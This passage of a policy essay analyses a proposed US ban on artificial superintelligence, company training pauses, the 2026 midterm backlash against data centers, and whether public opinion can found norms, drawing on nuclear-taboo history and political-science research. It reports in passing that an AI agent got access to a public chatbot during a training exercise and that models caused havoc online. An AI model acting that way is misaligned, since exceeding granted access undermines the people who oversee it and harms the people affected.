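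Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their first proposal, in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, would have banned any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day they announced this, and Brockman said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person. The proposed ban could thus have outlawed a product already on the market. By 23 September the definition covered AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to the text in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, regardless of how well it performs other tasks.

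Even under the narrower definition, regulators would find it hard to decide how many domains count as "most". The bill would also restrict systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). A court that read the deception criterion strictly might apply it to models that people already use.

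The bill combines the ban, which has no end date, with a temporary pause on advanced AI. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the official in charge would revise every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not already out. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. An administration that disliked the law could not get around it by leaving the department unstaffed, because the pause would then continue. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it.

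People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter. The department could also order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Because an American ban would not bind anyone abroad, the bill would make it national policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to hinder its development elsewhere.

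The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee in November. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, and Sanders says he will revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027 (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*).

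Until it passes, the bill is elite uptake only in words, though they come from legislators who can vote on it. It has made less progress than the nuclear freeze resolution, which won a vote in the House. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each, and many Democrats want something milder. Common Dreams reported that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. Even Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI campaigns on these dangers, said a more measured approach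 was necessary, though he praised the sponsors.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. A country that stops developing AI may fall behind a rival that continues, a concern Austria's parliament did not have to address in 1978. Sanders responded by urging Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

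### The president's position

Trump has rejected the idea behind the bill. In Executive Order 14409 he opposes what he calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, although the order includes some measures against national security risks. Sanders and Casar want almost exactly the licensing that the order excludes. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which describes superintelligence as a prize and shows that he does not consider it taboo.

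On 29 September Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House in which the companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits. The accord has no legal force, and the companies did not promise to refrain from building superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes it as a promise to "self-police", made after news that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been causing havoc on the internet.

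Trump also decided that year to call all AI "super intelligence", because he thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake. People who have picked up his usage could take a poll question about banning superintelligence to mean banning every chatbot, so polls from late 2026 onwards will need to define the word.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken steps that disadvantaged them. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It says that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

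The technology news site TechCrunch, as cited by InfoCom, links OpenAI's pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent got access to a public chatbot during a training exercise. A company that stops work after an accident may only be trying to avoid another, and it would probably do the same even if the public wanted superintelligence.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company has accepted some kind of rule, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, built restricted computing clusters that would be harder to steal from, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said Anthropic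 would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

It is hard to say how much the six-week delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic had recently gone public, and its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

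METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a year that lost six weeks would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The real loss is probably smaller than six weeks, because delaying one stage of training does not stop all other progress.

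Both companies seem to be adopting the rule that a developer should not train or release a more powerful model until its safeguards are good enough. There are some signs of acceptance in Hart's sense, because each company wants the rule to apply to its competitors as well as itself. But self-interest would lead them to the same request, since a company that has slowed down gains if its rivals have to slow down too. In any case, the rule only requires safeguards to come first, so a company can follow it without giving up on building more powerful models.

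It is unclear whether public opinion influenced any of this. The companies cited security, loss of control and competition. The two November announcements came less than four weeks after an election in which voters turned against the industry, but OpenAI's pause and Amodei's first essay came before the election. Historians could trace the nuclear freeze campaign's effect on Reagan's speeches because his advisers wrote memos about how to deal with the campaign. No similar papers from the companies are available. The incidents explain OpenAI's pause well enough without public pressure, and Anthropic's delay could reflect sincere worry, a wish to shape the coming laws, or both.

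### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. In the NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports exit polling in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

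These figures look very different from the survey around the start of June, in which only 6 percent of registered voters put AI among their two most important issues. Voters may well care more about AI after a summer of alarming news. But they can call any number of issues "major", while the June survey allowed only two. A poll of Wisconsin voters before the election found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Exit polls also found that voters were more worried about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

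The NBC result is also hard to apply to superintelligence. Miranda Nazzaro and Rachel Frazin say the question was about data centers, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered AI and data centers together. Either way, someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of human extinction would have given the same answer.

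Opposition to data centers probably did help Democrats. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 48 percent of those who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 percent for the Republican. A link remained after accounting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, but it can't show which opinion came first. Aidan Yao, an investment strategist, told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, which seems exaggerated given voters' answers in exit polls. CBS found that most Republicans opposed having a data center nearby and predominantly voted Republican anyway, much as communities in Massachusetts had once voted for both the freeze and Reagan.

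Politicians who liked data centers began to act as if they were afraid of the voters. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centers, though he gave no sign that he had come to share the public's view of them. The consumer group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called his policy a pause "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction, and beat him.

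Under public pressure, Trump also made concessions on electricity bills, though he still refused to limit AI itself. He asked technology companies, utilities and governors to sign a pledge to protect households from higher electricity costs, and he ordered data centers to pay "energy dividends" to the communities around them.

### Voting on data centers

Voters also decided directly on local limits to data centers. The election site Ballotpedia and the broadcaster CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Sanders gave a slightly different count in a Senate speech on 2 December, saying that 46 of 47 communities had voted to halt or limit construction (Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*).

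The nuclear freeze did nearly as well at the polls in 1982, but its ballot measures were mostly advisory. Some of the data center measures were advisory too, while others imposed bans, temporary halts, limits on energy use or a requirement that voters approve each new project. With a binding measure, a town could stop construction on its own land without the agreement of Congress, the president or China. In this respect, binding measures are more like Austria's vote on Zwentendorf than like a national poll about superintelligence.

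Most opponents, however, had local reasons. Asked in the August survey to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned damage to the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the companies behind it. Steinhauser says data centers represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI, as well as anger about energy prices. His group has an interest in that reading, but the two motives can mix, and CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centers in their community.

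The ballots may slow the companies somewhat, since they need data centers to train and run their models. Analysts quoted in the Free Press Journal thought that builders might move projects to other states, and that tighter regulation was more likely than broad bans. The votes also show that AI companies can lose when the public decides directly. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters rejected candidates backed by the industry.

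### Democrats and the next presidential election

Supporters of a ban claimed the election as a mandate. The day after the vote, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the House bill's original backers, called for her party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda from "day 1". In his December speech, Sanders cited the local ballots, as well as polls in which 70 percent opposed data centers in their communities and 81 percent thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. These results are good evidence that voters want Congress to act, but people who want regulation don't necessarily want a permanent ban.

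When he introduced the bill, Sanders also said that presidential candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Likely Democratic candidates for 2028 have started talking about AI, but about regulating it rather than banning superintelligence. In September Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

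Both governors are offering guardrails, which most voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred to a ban. Data for Progress found support for the Sanders and Casar proposal, which goes further. A candidate who has seen both polls can leave superintelligence legal and still believe that most voters agree with him.

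## What the nuclear evidence implies for a superintelligence ban

Read together, the survey experiments on nuclear weapons and the polls on superintelligence seem to show that a public majority counts for little. Written out, the argument has six steps:

1. The American public would accept the use of nuclear weapons.
2. No state has used one in war since 1945.
3. So leaders and officials carry the norm against using them.
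4. Majorities of Americans oppose building superintelligence.
5. The people who decide whether to build it have not adopted a ban.
6. So majority support founds no norm by itself.

There is good evidence for most of the premises, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

### Are the premises true?

Recent surveys support the claim that the public would accept nuclear use, at least against an enemy that cannot strike back with nuclear weapons. But some of the people who would back a president who ordered a strike would prefer that he didn't, so their acceptance is not a demand. Opponents of superintelligence, however, want its development stopped. Leaders who decline to do what the public merely permits may still give way when the public wants something forbidden.

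Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, but this does not show that elites hold a norm against using them. That inference assumes that a norm exists and that, because the public does not hold it, elites must. However, calculation explains much of the restraint, and other people's disapproval, rather than their own, held back Eisenhower and Dulles.

Whether majorities oppose superintelligence depends on what pollsters ask. Most Americans would support a conditional ban, but far fewer want a permanent one when they can choose a milder option.

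Policymakers have not adopted a ban, but it is early. In September 2023, little more than three years ago, the AI Policy Institute found majority support for preventing superintelligence, while Austrian campaigners took eight years to get from their first protest drive to the vote on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant.

### Keeping a norm and founding one

Even if the first five steps are all true, the nuclear ones show at most that mass support is not necessary for keeping a norm. They do not show the conclusion, which is that mass support is not sufficient for starting one.

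The nuclear premises therefore add nothing to the argument. Only the two premises about superintelligence bear on how norms begin, and together they mean that one majority has not yet obtained a ban. That refutes a view few people hold, that a majority in a poll produces a norm at once.

If anything, the early history of the nuclear taboo points the other way, since on Tannenwald's account public pressure helped to establish it.

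Keeping a norm is also easier than founding one. A new president takes office when everybody already expects nuclear weapons to stay unused, and he complies by doing nothing. Each year without a nuclear attack makes another seem more normal. Founding a norm against superintelligence means changing what people expect while companies keep building more capable models, which make AI development seem more normal. Stopping those companies would also require Congress to act, so the political deadlock that helps keep nuclear weapons unused would let AI development continue.

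### Two different kinds of decision

A president decides on a nuclear strike with a few advisers, in a crisis and usually in secret. The public can hardly take part in that decision, though it can punish the president afterwards.

The public has more ways to obstruct the development of superintelligence than a nuclear strike. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and for years they will need engineers who could work elsewhere, investors who could sell, customers who pay every month, and land and electricity for data centers. Public opposition can affect all of these. Communities have voted to restrict data centers, for example.

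The rule is also harder to apply to continuous work. Everyone would know that a nuclear weapon had gone off over a city, but a company could reach superintelligence by small steps, each looking much like the last, and people who oppose the result might never know when to object.

A state that will not use its nuclear weapons still has them and can still deter an attack, whereas a ban on developing superintelligence would deny the developer the technology altogether. Attempts to stop governments from testing, building or owning nuclear weapons are closer precedents. Three nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests in 1963 after years of protest, but the superpowers never agreed to a freeze, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. This record is a better reason for pessimism about a superintelligence ban than the surveys about Iran.

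### Do majorities get their way?

If American policy ignored majorities in general, the conclusion might be true for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. The best-known evidence that it ignores them is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. For 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, they recorded whether the government made the change within four years. They also estimated support for each proposal among Americans in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, and coded the positions of major interest groups.

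They then estimated how strongly each group's preferences predicted the outcome, first one group at a time and then all three together. Bashir (2015), who disputes the result, reprints the coefficients. A larger coefficient means that policy follows that group's preferences more closely.

| Whose preferences | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th income percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
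| Affluent citizens (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens seem to have practically no influence once their model includes the affluent and interest groups. They inferred that ordinary people get what they want only when the affluent or organized interests want it too.

Middle-income and affluent citizens want nearly the same things, so it is hard to tell which group the government is following. Their preferences correlate at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error. Bashir ran a simulation in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, and Gilens and Page's method still gave an estimate of almost zero in more than a fifth of trials. That figure is unreliable because the simulation kept only about one in twenty of the datasets it generated, and those had unusually low coefficients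 for average citizens. When the simulation keeps every dataset and leaves the outcome as a continuous score instead of a yes or no, fewer than 1 percent of trials give a result near zero.

Counting how often each group got its way gives stronger evidence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien report in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 89.6 percent of the proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be chance. But when only the affluent favored a change, the government made it 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when only the middle did.

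When the middle and the affluent want the same policies, the middle can get what it wants even if politicians listen only to the affluent. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, points out that the two groups tend to rank policies in a similar order even when their levels of support differ by more than 10 points. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, objected to this defense and found that the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this advantage came from 5.1 percent of the data and amounted to about 20 policies in more than two decades. Gilens is right that people who get their way by coincidence have no power, but coincidence may be enough for a campaigner who wants a particular law.

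Gilens had also analyzed only the proposals on which income groups clearly differed. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this created a statistical illusion known as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of two sets of data vanishes when the sets are combined. Among proposals that the poor liked more than the affluent did, more support from the poor went with a better chance of adoption, and the same was true among proposals that the poor liked less. But the proposals the poor liked more had a lower chance of adoption overall, so in the combined data their support seems to make no difference.

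Enns concludes that these data can't show whether policymakers respond to middle-income people. When he treats the public as a whole, its preferences predict policy change with a coefficient of 3.11, compared with 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The gap between the public and business is within the margin of error. Enns uses a different scale from Gilens and Page, so his coefficients can't be compared with theirs. The data also don't cover billionaires, who matter here because some of them own or run AI companies.

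The superintelligence bill has supporters among voters of both parties, but two legislators on the left introduced it, and that may hurt it in the Senate more than the wishes of the rich do. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and judged that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent.

This evidence does not show that a majority is powerless, but it does not show that a majority can count on getting what it wants either. According to Bashir, even when at least 80 percent of middle-income Americans favored a change, it happened only 47 percent of the time, against 23 percent when neither the middle nor the affluent favored it. A ban on superintelligence would face the same bias toward the status quo. Gilens and Page's four-year limit gives a rough idea of how long to wait for a ban. Counted from September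 2023, it ends in September 2027.

### When business loses

Average results across hundreds of policies don't show that people care about some of them far more than others. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on who may take control of companies in Europe and Japan, a subject that bores most voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. He attributes this to their skill at lobbying and to legislators' deference to them, and thinks campaign donations matter much less. Legislators lose no votes by deferring to managers on a dull subject, but deference becomes risky when the public starts paying attention, as it did with executive pay. "Business power goes down as political salience goes up," he writes in a passage quoted in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*.

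A large study of American lobbying supports him. According to an essay in American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith looked at well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Voters often notice the issues that unite business.

AI companies have good reason to prefer that the public pay little attention to AI policy. Few legislators can judge for themselves whether a training run is dangerous, so they are likely to defer to the people who build the models. This deference broke down over data centers in 2026, when voters saw the buildings and the electricity bills. Superintelligence gives voters no comparable building or bill to react to, and even those who fear extinction from AI have seldom made it a priority.

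Public attention would not necessarily bring a ban. Culpepper's argument implies that companies lose some of their control over the rules when the public pays attention, but a legislator who no longer defers to them could still choose the guardrails that most voters prefer. His cases also lacked a foreign rival. AI companies can point to one, and that argument still works when the public is paying attention. A decade later, Culpepper thought that quiet politics was still flourishing alongside the noisier, populist kind.

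### What a firm would have to lose

Suppose a company feels no obligation to hold back from building superintelligence and only compares its expected gain with its expected losses. It will still hold back if three kinds of loss add up to more than the gain: legal losses from fines and forced closures; commercial losses from departing customers and investors and from blocked sites; and staffing losses when people quit or refuse to join.

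The numbers in this example are invented. The firm expects to gain $20 billion. It sees a 5 percent chance of a law that would cost it $40 billion, so its expected legal loss is $2 billion. It also expects to lose $1 billion in business and $1 billion through departures. Its expected losses total $4 billion, which is less than its expected gain, so it builds.

Suppose a poll then finds that public disapproval has risen from 50 to 70 percent. If nobody votes differently, cancels a subscription or turns down a job, the losses are still $4 billion and the firm still builds, as it would at 90 percent. Disapproval can change the firm's decision only if it raises at least one of the three losses.

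Suppose disapproval stays at 70 percent but the opponents organize. The chance of the law rises to 30 percent, towns refuse permits for data centers, some large customers leave, and engineers start to resign.

| Expected loss, in billions of dollars (invented) | Unorganized 70% | Organized 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 2 | 12 |
| Commercial | 1 | 5 |
| Staffing | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 21 |

The firm now abstains, because building would cost it $1 billion more than it would gain. Most of the increase in cost comes from the threat of a law, which only legislators can pass. Without that threat, the total cost would be $11 billion, and the firm would build despite the boycotts and resignations. Customers and employees could stop it without legislators, but only if they cost it more than $18 billion between them. If the employees who matter most are senior researchers, their refusal is a kind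 of elite uptake.

The firm's own view of the danger can have the same effect without public pressure. If its directors came to believe they had a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system, and they valued the damage at $170 billion, the expected gain would fall by $17 billion to $3 billion. The original losses of $4 billion would then be enough to stop them.

Governments face a similar calculation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with two authors from the Future of Life Institute, models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and an uncontrolled superintelligence harms both states whoever builds it. If governments think that harm is small compared with the prize for winning, they race, and they are most tempted to do so when the race is close. If they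 think the harm is large enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they think it falls between these levels, each would prefer that both pause but fears pausing alone, as Bicchieri's norm-followers do.

Roussel and colleagues list opinion polls among the signs that people increasingly fear losing control, and infer that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. But their model includes only the governments' own fear, and Trump still seems to think mostly about the gains from winning the race. A frightened public changes the outcome if it frightens its leaders or punishes them for racing, though the model leaves out the second possibility.

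### Pressure and persuasion

The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel distinguished two ways that international norms enter a country's politics. In the first, campaigners and voters put pressure on leaders, who comply to avoid the consequences of resisting. In the second, which he called elite learning, leaders come to believe in the norm themselves, often with little public pressure. He expected pressure to matter most in countries whose governments are open to organized groups, such as the United States, and learning to matter most where leaders are insulated from society. Gorbachev is a good example of elite learning if Western peace activists did change his mind.

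A country can also move from one route to the other. Austrian politicians banned nuclear power under pressure in 1978 and came to believe in the ban after Chernobyl. In AI, the Texas governor's retreat on data center permits looks like a response to pressure. Amodei's decision to delay Anthropic's next model looks more like learning, though it may have been a way to shape the coming laws. Public opinion may also contribute to learning. If public support can make officials more willing to endorse nuclear use, news of public opposition to superintelligence might make them warier of superintelligence.

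Those who think elite uptake is indispensable can argue that a superintelligence ban would need somebody to decide which systems count, inspect data centers and punish companies that hide training runs. Customers can't boycott a model they have never heard of. Public attention also fades, as it did after 1982, while a statute stays in force until somebody repeals it. Even the Zwentendorf vote became a lasting rule only because parliament wrote it into law. Public disapproval alone came closest to restraining Eisenhower, but he also had allied governments to consider.

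The best reply is that successful mass pressure normally produces elite uptake. Governments seldom impose a costly rule on a powerful industry or on their own armed forces unless someone makes them. Public pressure came before the first laws on women's suffrage, the end of atmospheric nuclear testing and Austria's ban on nuclear power. Officials had to act in the end, but that doesn't show that the pressure failed, because its purpose was to make them act.

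That reply is right about the way many norms begin, but it goes too far in calling elite uptake the usual result. Large majorities wanted the nuclear freeze in the United States and the ban treaty in Japan, but politicians in both countries found that they could refuse and still win elections. These cases include no equally clear counterexample to the claim that elite uptake is indispensable, although half a dozen cases are too few to establish a general rule.
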